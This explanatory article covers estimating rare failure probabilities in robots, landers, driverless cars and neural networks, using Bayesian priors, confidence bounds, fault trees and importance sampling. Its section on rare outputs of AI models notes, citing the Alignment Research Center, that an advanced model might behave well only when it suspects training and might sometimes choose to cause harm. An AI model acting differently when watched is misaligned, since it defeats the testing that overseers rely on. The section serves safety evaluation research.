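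Schiaparelli's five-second limit resembles the repair for a gate that rejects too much, because it made the software accept the radar again after repeated failures. It didn't help, because the software kept the wrong orientation and used it to convert every new radar distance. Re-initialisation has to reset, or at least recheck, everything that goes into the calculation. According to the inquiry, the lander might still have landed safely if the software had used the radar to work out its orientation.

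The inquiry also recommended several sanity checks. One rejects negative altitudes, which is a sound use of zero probability because a lander above the surface can't also be below it. Another limits how much the altitude may change in one second. That check would have caught Schiaparelli's error, but a similar one misled HAKUTO-R six years later, because a lander's height above the ground can change by kilometres as it crosses a cliff. A failed jump check is therefore a good reason to re-examine all the inputs rather than permanently discard one.

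### Lost particles and rounded numbers

Some robots track their position with a particle filter, which keeps a large set of guesses about that position, called particles. The software moves each particle as the robot moves and weights it by how well the sensor readings fit that position. It then draws a new set, copying particles with high weights and dropping those with low ones. The software takes the share of particles in a region as the probability that the robot is there, so a region with no particles has a probability of zero.

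A particle filter can give the robot's true position zero probability without any mistake in the code. If a position has a probability of one in 10,000, a filter with 1,000 particles has about a 90% chance of putting none of them there. If the robot is actually there, perhaps because its wheels slipped, the software has no particle to copy and will keep choosing the best of the wrong positions.

The usual repair is to replace a few particles with random ones at each update. This can be slow. If the software scatters 10 random particles over a map of 10,000 cells at each update, a given cell receives one about every 1,000 updates. Many designs therefore add more random particles when all the existing ones fit the readings badly, which suggests the robot may be somewhere else.

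Computer arithmetic can also produce a zero. In the crossing example, the ground radar stays silent over 5% of holes and 90% of solid patches, so each silent scan divides the odds of a hole by 18. If the program stores the probability of a hole as a standard 32-bit number, about 35 silent scans make it too small to represent, and the computer stores 0 instead, which is called underflow. At ten scans a second, this happens in three and a half seconds. A 64-bit number underflows after about 250 silent scans.

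The probability of a hole reaches zero much sooner if the program calculates it by subtracting the stored probability of solid ground from 1. Near 1, a 64-bit floating-point number is precise to only about 16 decimal digits. If the chance of a hole starts at 3%, the computer rounds the probability of solid ground to exactly 1 after about a dozen silent scans. The probability of a hole is then exactly 0, and no later alarm can raise it.

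Storing log odds prevents both problems, because each scan adds or subtracts a moderate number, but the log odds can still fall too low after many silent scans. Ten silent scans take the log odds of a hole from −15 to about −141 decibels, and the robot then needs 13 alarms to get back above the break-even point of −14. After 100 silent scans, it needs 129 alarms. This would be right if every scan were independent and the ground never changed, but a badly aimed radar can miss the same hole a hundred times, and a crust can weaken in the rain.

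Occupancy maps divide the surroundings into cells and store the log odds that each is occupied. The software that builds them often clamps these values, which means it keeps them between fixed limits. A map of holes can do the same. With a lower limit of −40 decibels, or about one in 10,000, three alarms are enough to change the robot's decision, however many scans without an alarm came before.

The limit has to suit the stakes. With a person below the slope, the break-even point is also −40 decibels, so the risk estimate of a robot with this clamp could never fall low enough for it to cross, even on concrete. A limit of −60 decibels would let it cross, but when only the robot was at risk, it would then take five alarms to make it decide against crossing. The clamp is a crude allowance for errors that the radar model leaves out, and the designers must estimate how large those errors might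 be.

### Objects that don't fit the list

A program that classifies objects usually divides a total probability of 1 among the types on its list. If the list is "rock", "sand" and "crust", those three probabilities still add up to 1 when the robot is looking at ice. Adding an "other" class lets the program assign some probability to the object being something not on the list. The robot then needs a sensible way to behave towards something it can't identify.

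Uber's self-driving test car had an "other" class when it killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed how the software classified her and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
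| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but three design choices kept the software from predicting that she would cross. The software treated anything in the "other" class as stationary. Whenever it reclassified an object, it stopped using that object's earlier positions, which in her case would have shown steady movement across the road. And it did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk.

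According to the NTSB, Uber's software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks, but it could predict that they would cross there only by following their movement while consistently classifying them as pedestrians. In Tempe, it never classified the woman as a pedestrian. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety* states instead that the system could not classify an object as a pedestrian unless the object was near a crosswalk.

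Uber's staff knew that people crossed in the middle of the road. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, their operators had occasionally met such pedestrians, and operator training covered these encounters. But none of this had changed the software's assumption about where pedestrians go. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history when it reclassified the object and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk.

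The crash had other causes besides the missing prediction. When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second to guard against false alarms. The operator, whom Uber relied on to step in, had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

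In 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reported that Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control to ignore detections of stationary objects when the car was approaching at 62 mph or more. Ford did this because the system might falsely detect stationary objects at long distances. At those speeds, the cruise control behaves as though every such detection were false.

In two fatal crashes in 2024, Fords using BlueCruise, the company's hands-free driving system, failed to stop for stationary vehicles. NTSB (2026) concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both. In the Philadelphia crash, it gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol impairment. Whatever part the speed rule played, it is a clear example of a zero that designers chose on purpose. Braking hard for an object that isn't there is dangerous on a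 motorway, so they had a reason to discount the reports. A rule that required stronger evidence at high speed would also have discounted them, but enough reports could still have had an effect.

### The model as an assumption with probability one

Fixing every gate, filter and list still leaves the analysis that produced the robot's probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an analysis gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that the analysis is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the analysis is sound. Then:

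P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

A designer who uses the figure from the analysis, P(X given A), as P(X) has implicitly set P(A) to 1.

Suppose a new model of the doubtful ground puts the chance of a collapse at one in a million. The designers think there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, and a 1% chance of a collapse if it is. Then:

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00000099 + 0.0001 ≈ 0.000101

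This is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the model's figure of one in a million. About 99% of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, so lowering the model's figure to one in a billion would make almost no difference.

For a robot that risks only itself, the correction hardly matters, because it lowers the expected value of crossing from just under 10 to 9.97. With a person below the slope and a loss of 100,000, crossing has an expected value of 9.9 under the model's figure but −0.1 under the corrected one, so the robot should take the detour. Ord and colleagues make the general point that the correction is important when the calculated probability is very low and the stakes are very high.

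In an extreme example, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. A number that small depends on the physics and the calculations being right, and no one can be that sure of either.

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an analysis can fail into three. The underlying theory may be inadequate (T is the statement that it is adequate), the model built from it may be inadequate (M), or someone may have made a mistake in the calculations (C). If calculation errors are independent of the other two:

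P(A) = P(T) × P(M given T) × P(C)

If the soil theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model of this particular crust 99% and the code 99.9%, then P(A) is about 98.8%. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the crust model, so extra checking would help most there.

Schiaparelli had a problem of this kind. Before the flight, engineers simulated the landing many times with random variations, but their parachute model left out the way a parachute's area pulses when it opens at supersonic speed. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory later used a more detailed model, many of its simulated landings exceeded the rotation sensor's limit. Running the original simulation more times would have made the estimate of P(X given A) more precise, but it would not have helped determine whether A was true.

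The inquiry also found a sign error in Schiaparelli's software that had no influence on the crash. Because some errors are harmless, Ord and colleagues ask whether a theory or model is adequate for its purpose rather than correct in every detail. P(not-A) should count only the mistakes that could change the answer.

### How often analyses are wrong

Ord and colleagues collected evidence on error rates from several fields. One study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retraction usually requires a serious and noticeable flaw, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Hospital staff have strong reasons to be careful, yet about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dose error. Roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British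 Medical Journal* had mistakes, and audits of spreadsheets in everyday use found error rates of around 88%.

These figures don't apply directly to a robot. Most of the 11% were rounding and transcription mistakes, many of which may not have affected any conclusion, and a spreadsheet can contain an error in a cell that nobody uses. The retraction figure is more relevant because it concerns serious flaws, but it comes from biomedicine. The lander crashes don't provide a rate either, because no one publishes an inquiry into a flawed model that did no harm. Given this evidence, a P(not-A) of around 1% is reasonable for the crossing, and one in a million is very hard to defend.

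Long arguments are especially likely to contain an error. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State took about 30 steps to conclude that the chance of a disaster was below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the analysis would be about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the two-in-a-billion limit.

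The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the case for that collider's safety after it had been running for five years. The case relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind. But people can only observe a planet that has survived, so they would see the same thing even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The conclusion held up even though the argument was unsound, so P(X given not-A) can be much smaller than 1.

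### The guess inside the formula

An obvious objection is that P(X given not-A) is itself a guess, because nobody can calculate how dangerous the ground would be without knowing how the model is wrong. Ord and colleagues accept this and call it the hardest term to estimate. Replacing a careful figure of one in a million with one in 10,000 may look like replacing science with a made-up number.

But leaving the term out is also a guess, because it sets the product of P(X given not-A) and P(not-A) to zero, which is harder to defend than almost any other value. Designers can avoid choosing a precise figure by working backwards from the decision. With a person below the slope, crossing is worthwhile only if P(X) is below about one in 10,000. If P(not-A) is 1%, then P(X given not-A) has to be below about 1%. The designers then only have to decide whether they have a good reason to think it is that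 low.

The guess doesn't change the decision for the robot that risks only itself. Even if a collapse were certain whenever the model was wrong, P(X) would be about 1%, well below the break-even point of 3.8%, and crossing would be worth 7.4.

Ord and colleagues use the same method for the Large Hadron Collider. They suppose, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and that the safety argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think that anyone relying on a lower figure should justify it, though they don't claim that the actual chance is higher.

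Another objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean the risk is lower than the analysis says. Ord and colleagues reply that when a figure is already close to zero, there is very little room below it and a great deal above. This is convincing for a figure of one in a million, but it would not be for a model that gave a 30% chance of collapse, since a mistake there could be in either direction.

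A third worry is that the formula would rule out every action, because no one can prove that any action is perfectly safe. Ord and colleagues give the example of dropping a pencil. Dropping it seems no more likely to destroy the world than holding on to it, since there is no plausible mechanism for either, so the two possibilities cancel out. The same reasoning applies to the crossing. Giving the detour a value of exactly 0, as we have so far, assumes that the designers are certain it is safe. If the case for the detour has the same two 1% figures and the same loss of 100,000, its expected value is about −10, and crossing, at −0.1, is once again the better choice. The correction favours the detour only if the designers have better grounds for trusting it, such as a long history of robots using that route.

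A second argument can reduce the doubt if it is independent of the first. Suppose the robot also tests the crust with a heavy probe, and this test also has a 1% chance of being misleading. The chance that both the model and the test are wrong is then one in 10,000. If the chance of a collapse in that case is still 1%, P(X) falls to about two in a million. But two checks that share an input can fail together. An error in Schiaparelli's estimated orientation spoiled both its height calculation and the check on that calculation, because both used the estimate.

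### A short audit

A reviewer can look for most of these zeros by testing the robot in simulation and asking its designers a few questions.

1. Find every place where the software discards or overrides a reading. Replay a case in which the reading is true and the prediction is wrong, such as a cliff edge, and time how long the software takes to accept it.
2. For every check that compares two quantities, put the error into the one the designers trust. See whether the software can identify it or blames the other one every time.
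3. Move the robot without telling the software, and see whether it can work out its new position.
4. Give it a thousand readings that say the ground is safe, followed by readings that say it is not. Count how many it needs before its decision changes, and compare that with the number it could collect before acting.
5. Show it a moving object that is on no list, and make the classification change several times. Check that the predicted path still uses the object's earlier positions.
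6. Compare any lower limit on a probability with the break-even probability for the worst loss the robot could cause. If the limit is higher, no amount of evidence will let the robot act.
7. For each probability taken from a model, ask the designers for P(not-A) and for the largest P(X given not-A) at which their decision would stay the same. Then ask why they think the true value is below it.

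## Estimating the chance of failure from a record without failures

After removing the accidental zeros, the designers still need a value for p. Their only direct evidence is the record of 20 crossings without a failure. Several standard statistical methods can be applied to such a record, and here they give values from 0 to 15%, a range that includes the break-even probability of 3.8%.

| Method | Figure for p after 20 clean crossings | Expected value of crossing at that figure | Clean crossings needed to get below break-even |
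|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Jeffreys prior | 2.4% | 3.8 | 13 |
| Laplace's rule of succession | 4.5% | −1.8 | 25 |
| Exact 95% upper bound | 13.9% | −26.2 | 77 |
| Rule of three | 15% | −29 | 79 |

The observed frequency of failure is 0 after one clean crossing or a million, so it doesn't reflect the length of the record. The other methods take the length into account, but they don't all calculate the same quantity.

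### Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced the rule of succession in the 18th century. After n trials without a failure, it puts the chance that the next one fails at 1/(n + 2). The rule assumes that every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally plausible before the first trial, which statisticians call a uniform prior. It follows in four steps:

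1. If the chance of failure is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all values of p from 0 to 1 is 1/(n + 1). This is the probability of n clean trials for someone who doesn't know p.
3. By the same calculation, the probability of n + 1 clean trials is 1/(n + 2).
4. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the chance that the next trial is clean after n clean ones, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that it fails is the remainder, 1/(n + 2).

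For the crossing this is 1/22, or 4.5%. The rule works as though the designers had seen one failure and one success before the record began.

The statistician Harold Jeffreys devised a prior that adds only half a failure and half a success. It gives more weight to values of p close to 0 or 1, and its main advantage is that it leads to the same conclusions whether one works with probabilities, odds or some other scale. After n clean trials the estimate is 0.5/(n + 1), which for the crossing is 0.5/21, or 2.4%. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) mentions that some regulatory guidance suggests this prior.

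A robot that uses the Jeffreys prior should therefore cross, and one that uses Laplace's rule should take the detour, although both have the same record of 20 clean crossings and neither has made an arithmetic error. If the designers add *a* imaginary failures and *a* imaginary successes to a record of *n* clean crossings, the estimated chance of failure is *a*/(*n* + 2*a*). With 20 clean crossings, this estimate reaches the break-even point when *a* is 5/6, so the robot should cross if *a* is smaller and take the detour if it is larger. The two priors lead to different decisions for every record of 13 to 23 clean crossings, and a longer record would resolve the disagreement.

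Neither prior describes what an engineer would believe, because both put the chance of losing the robot on its first crossing at 50%, and nobody would send it out at that risk. Laplace was aware of the problem. He used his rule to calculate odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow, given 5,000 years of sunrises, but added that the odds were far higher for anyone who understood why it rises. If the designers' experience of similar ground were worth one failure in 20 earlier crossings, the estimate after 20 more crossings without a failure would be 1/40, or 2.5%. The designers would have to defend that comparison, though. If they can defend only some features of a prior, they can use the set of all priors with those features.

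Laplace's rule also depends on how the designers list the outcomes, because the general version adds one imaginary observation for each outcome on the list. If they replace "robot lost" with three entries for the crust collapsing, a wheel jamming and the robot tipping over, the total chance of losing the robot rises from 1/22 (about 4.5%) to 3/24 (12.5%), although the ground is the same.

The estimates in the table are averages over all possible values of p, as an expected-value calculation requires. Under the uniform prior, there is a 56% probability that p is below the break-even point of 3.8%, but the robot should still take the detour. Because p can be much further above 3.8% than below it, the robot could lose more by skipping the detour than it could gain.

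### Why a 95% bound is not a 95% probability

The exact upper bound can be calculated without a prior. It is the failure probability p at which a record with no failures would have only a 5% chance of occurring. For the crossing, (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%.

The rule of three is a shortcut to the same bound. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With 20 crossings, the shortcut gives 15%, slightly above the exact figure, and the gap shrinks as the record grows.

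The bound means that if p were 13.9% or more, 20 clean crossings in a row would happen at most 5% of the time. This is not the same as a 95% probability that p is below 13.9%. Zhao and colleagues stress that the two kinds of confidence have very different meanings, even though people base decisions on both.

The difference can be large. Suppose a survey has found that 99% of the crusts in a region are rotten, with a 20% chance of giving way at each crossing, and 1% are sound, with a 1% chance. One crust has held for all 20 crossings. A rotten crust would hold that long 1.2% of the time and a sound one 82% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this crust is rotten is 58%. The 95% upper bound on the chance of failure per crossing is still 13.9%, but the actual chance is more likely than not to be 20%.

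With a uniform prior, p has a 95% probability of being below 13.3%, so the two readings almost agree. Anyone who treats the bound as a probability has in effect assumed a uniform prior.

### How long a test has to be

The rule of three also gives the number of failure-free trials needed to show with 95% confidence that p is below some limit. That number is about 3 divided by the limit, so a limit of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials. A limit of one in 10,000, the break-even point with a person below the slope, takes about 30,000. If one trial ends in failure, the designers need about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to support the limit of one in 1,000.

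A safe robot can easily fail such a test. If its true chance of failure is one in 2,000, half the limit, it will complete 3,000 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. If the chance is one in 10,000, it will do so 74% of the time.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA drew attention to this problem for life-critical software in the early 1990s. If the limit is one failure in a billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours without a failure. That would take one computer about 340,000 years, or a thousand computers about 340 years.

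Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, later did the same calculation for driverless cars. According to Zhao and colleagues, the RAND study used the 2013 rate for human drivers in the United States, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2019 that road testing alone would require infeasible distances to demonstrate such low rates.

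### Driverless mileage in 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. This is about 4 million miles short of the RAND figure, but people have died in crashes involving them.

The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving Waymos, though there may have been others. The Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three. Two happened before the end of June 2026. One was a collision in San Francisco between at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo. The other was in Arizona in September 2025. According to the Arizona Daily Star's *Data*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by a car that then fled. The third crash was in Dallas in August 2026, after the mileage count ends.

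At the 2013 human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 271.3 million miles would lead to about three deaths. Waymo's record has two, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would have two or fewer about 43% of the time. The 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is 2.3 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate, and bringing it down to the human rate would take about 578 million miles in total with no further deaths. Counting only crashes that a Waymo caused would reduce the number of deaths to zero and the bound to 1.10, almost exactly the human rate. But a fair comparison would then also have to exclude human drivers who were not at fault, which would lower the human rate.

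Waymo itself says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. It can say more about crashes with a serious injury or a death, because these are more common. By its own count, it had about three, where human drivers would have had about 58. In three of its cities it had none, so the rule of three applies to them directly:

| City | Driverless miles | Human rate of serious or fatal crashes per million miles | 95% upper bound for Waymo |
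|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

None of the three records includes a serious crash, but they support different conclusions. In Los Angeles, the bound is well below the human rate. In Austin, it is only just below, and a stricter 97.5% bound would be about level with the human rate. In Atlanta, Waymo could be more dangerous than human drivers and still have had no serious crash.

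### Four assumptions behind the count

These calculations treat every trial as independent. Suppose the robots made the 20 crossings over four days, five a day in the same tracks, and whatever kept the crust firm for the first crossing each day kept it firm for the other four. The designers then have only four independent trials. Laplace's rule gives a failure probability of 1/6, or 17%, and the Jeffreys prior gives 10%, so both now favour the detour. Zhao and colleagues accept that miles on a road are not fully independent either, but consider the simple model a reasonable approximation in many practical cases.

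Counting every crossing also makes sense only if the robot has stayed the same. If the designers fitted new wheels after the twelfth crossing, only eight trials concern the present robot, and the estimates rise to 10% and 5.6%. Waymo's cars have changed too. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo had about 57 crashes of all kinds per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026. Waymo still pools the miles from different software releases, because separating them would leave too few miles per release for a statistical comparison. If the software has steadily improved, the pooled figure makes the current release look worse than it is, but a new release can introduce a fault that the earlier miles could not reveal.

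Zhao and colleagues suggest one argument for pooling. If a car's safety depends largely on a simple subsystem that does not use machine learning and can bring the car to a safe stop, the overall risk may stay roughly constant while the rest of the software changes. They call this only a first approximation, because new driving software also changes the emergencies that the subsystem must handle.

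A record covers only the conditions in which the robot operated. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities with little snow. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars dealt with construction sites, even though the Arizona Daily Star reported that none of its cars had been in a crash related to freeway construction in Phoenix.

Finally, whether a robot counts as safer depends on what it is compared with. In Waymo's data, human drivers have 0.39 serious or fatal crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, so the same robotaxi would look almost four times as good against the San Francisco figure. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* describes a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund. Over 50 million driverless miles,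 the study found 68% fewer crashes overall than among human drivers, but 4% more in Austin.

Crashes may not be counted in the same way for human drivers and driverless cars either. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, while until 2025 a driverless car that scraped its underside entering a car park counted as having crashed. Waymo also warns against confusing crashes with crashed vehicles. American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing the number of crashed robotaxis per million miles with the 1.9 figure would make robotaxis look nearly twice as dangerous as they are.

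### Near misses

The designers can learn about the risk of catastrophe from near misses. Suppose a wheel broke through the surface in 4 of the 20 crossings, but the robot drove out each time. If breaking through is the only way to get stuck, p is the chance of breaking through multiplied by the chance that the robot then can't get out.

With k failures in n trials, Laplace's rule gives (k + 1)/(n + 2), so the chance of breaking through the crust is 5/22, or 23%. Four escapes are too few for a good estimate of the chance of then getting stuck, but the designers can push a spare wheel through similar crust as often as they like without risking a robot. If the wheel gets stuck in 5 of 50 tests, the rule gives 6/52, or 11.5%. Multiplying the two chances gives a p of 2.6%, or 2.3% with the Jeffreys prior. Crossing is now the better choice under both priors, because the estimate relies mostly on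 observed events.

This method misses any catastrophe that is not preceded by a near miss. If the whole patch dropped into a cavity, the robot would be lost without a wheel breaking through first. The tests also have to use crust that behaves like the real crust.

Counting near misses can mislead if they are poorly chosen. Companies that test self-driving cars with a human on board often count disengagements, the times when the human takes over. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating these as a measure of safety. A company can improve its figure without making the car safer, and as the software improves, the human may come to trust it too much and fail to take over when needed.

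### Fault trees

A fault tree applies the same idea to a whole machine. It starts with the catastrophe and branches into the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it, until it reaches parts that engineers can test separately.

In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW assessed a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. They call relying on road tests alone the "approval trap", because the tests would take a large fleet many years. In their simplified example, a car has three sensors and brakes for a pedestrian if at least two detect the person. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Laplace's rule puts their chances of a miss at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. To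 reach the same figure by testing the car as a single unit would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume for this first analysis because a camera, a lidar and a radar work in different ways. But suppose that in one encounter in 10,000 a parked van hides the pedestrian from all three until it is too late. The car's chance of failing to brake in time is then about ten times the calculated figure. The test data would probably not reveal the problem, because there is a 90% chance that 1,000 encounters would include no such case.

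### Making failures common in simulation

A simulator can repeat a crossing millions of times without risking a real robot, but if failures are rare, most of the runs add little to the estimate. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation, then reweights the results to correct for the change.

Suppose the crust can give way only when the robot vibrates strongly, which happens in one crossing in 10,000. The designers simulate 1,000 crossings and make the robot vibrate strongly in half of them. This makes strong vibration 5,000 times more common than it really is, so each loss counts as 1/5,000 of a loss. If they see 100 losses, the estimate is 100/5,000 divided by 1,000 crossings, or one in 50,000. An ordinary simulation would need about 50,000 crossings to produce one loss on average.

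The difficulty is knowing which conditions to exaggerate. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, train a neural network to choose the disturbances at each moment according to the state of the system. They tested the method on four simulated systems and obtained reference values from 10 million ordinary runs of each. They then made ten attempts per method, with 50,000 samples in each attempt, and measured how far the estimates were from the reference value:

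| System | Chance of failure | Average error, ordinary simulation | Average error, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing pendulum | 2.0 in 100,000 | 81% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 5.9 in 100,000 | 28% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 in 100,000 | 54% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 in 100,000 | 74% | 9% |

Ordinary simulation estimates the chance of failure poorly because 50,000 runs of the pendulum produce only about one failure on average, so any one set of 50,000 may easily produce none or two.

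Importance sampling can also badly underestimate the chance of failure. Another version that Delecki and colleagues tested learned to push the pendulum in only one direction. The pendulum can fall either way, so this version found only half the failures, and its estimates averaged about half the true value. A third version, based on reinforcement learning, gave estimates for the two aircraft systems that averaged about a tenth of the true value. An engineer who saw only the low figure could not tell that the search had missed something. The method is correct on average only if the altered simulation gives some chance to every failure that could really happen.

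Even a perfect search covers only the disturbances the designers put into the simulator. Its result still depends on the model being right, as the one-in-a-million figure for the crust does.

### Rare outputs of AI models

For an AI model that writes text or suggests actions, the dangerous condition may be one unusual request among a huge number of possible ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest anything catastrophically harmful. Testers usually search for requests that lead to harmful suggestions and train the model until it stops making them.

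If the testers find no failures, they can only put an upper bound on the failure rate. A billion harmless answers to randomly chosen requests would put the 95% upper bound at three in a billion. At that rate, a model that answered a billion requests a day could still make three catastrophic suggestions a day. The Alignment Research Center adds that an advanced model might deliberately behave well when it suspects it is in training. Its record in training would then be weak evidence of how it would behave in use.

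The centre would like to estimate the chance of a catastrophic output without having to find one. A neural network turns its input into an output through a series of layers, each of which converts one list of numbers into another. The proposed method follows probabilities through the layers:

1. Describe the possible inputs with a probability distribution.
2. Work out roughly how the numbers will be distributed after the first layer, for example by fitting a bell curve with the right averages and correlations.
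3. Repeat this for every layer, including those of a second network that labels each output as catastrophic or not.
4. Read off the probability of the label "catastrophic".

In the centre's illustration, an output counts as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 respects at once. If the network features that produce each extreme are active 1% of the time and are independent, the chance of all 20 together is 10⁻⁴⁰, far too small to measure by sampling. This estimate depends as much on independence as the one for BMW's three sensors did. If one request in a million is of a kind that activates all 20 features together, the true probability is at least one in a million.

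The method was still far from practical use when the Alignment Research Center described it. In experiments it had not done better than importance sampling. Nobody knew how to build a second network that would detect the catastrophes that matter. The usual measures of fit also reward an accurate description of the model's typical behaviour, so the calculation could omit a feature that matters only in the rare dangerous case.

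The Alignment Research Center argues that even a rough estimate could be useful. Catastrophic actions are usually complicated, so a harmless model is very unlikely to take one by accident. A model that sometimes chose to cause harm would do so far more often, so an estimate that was wrong by a large factor might still be enough to distinguish the two.

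## Estimating when only part of the prior can be defended

The Jeffreys prior and Laplace's uniform prior lead to opposite decisions after 20 clean crossings, and neither describes what the designers believe. A prior gives a probability to every range of values of p, even 1.2% to 1.3%, and nobody has opinions that precise. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that people who must supply a complete prior tend to pick a convenient curve, which adds assumptions they can't justify. The answer depends on those assumptions when the record is short and has no failures, though a long record with many failures would outweigh them.

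The designers can instead state only what they can defend and keep the set of all priors that agree with it. Each prior gives an estimate of p from the same record, and the lowest and highest estimates form an interval.

### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys estimate are two cases of one formula. For k failures in n trials:

Estimate of p = (st + k) / (s + n)

Here t is the estimate before the record began, and s is the number of imaginary trials that estimate counts as. Laplace's rule has s = 2 and the Jeffreys prior has s = 1. Both have t = 1/2, and this starting estimate is their weak point.

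The statistician Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model uses Dirichlet distributions, a standard family of priors for the chances of several outcomes. It fixes the prior's weight, s, and lets the prior mean probability of failure, t, take every value between 0 and 1. After n trials with no failures, the estimated probability of failure is st/(s + n), which ranges from 0 to s/(s + n).

| s | Interval for p after 20 clean crossings | Expected value of crossing | Clean crossings needed to bring the whole interval below break-even |
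|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 4.8% | −2.4 to 10 | 26 |
| 2 | 0 to 9.1% | −13.6 to 10 | 51 |

Before the first crossing, the interval is 0 to 100%, which fairly represents knowing nothing. Walley's model also fixes a fault in Laplace's rule, which gave a higher estimate when the designers split "robot lost" into three kinds of loss. In Walley's model, the starting estimate for the three kinds together still ranges from 0 to 100%, so the split doesn't change the interval.

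The choice of s is disputed because no data can settle it. The value of s controls how fast the interval shrinks. One clean trial cuts the upper end from 100% to 50% if s is 1, but only to 67% if s is 2. One argument for 2 is that the set then includes the uniform prior, so the interval contains the estimate from Laplace's rule. With s = 1, the set includes the Jeffreys prior but not the uniform one. The argument for 1 is that a larger s makes the robot learn more slowly without any evidence that it should. At the crossing, the upper end exceeds the break-even probability if s is above 0.8, so both usual values leave the decision open.

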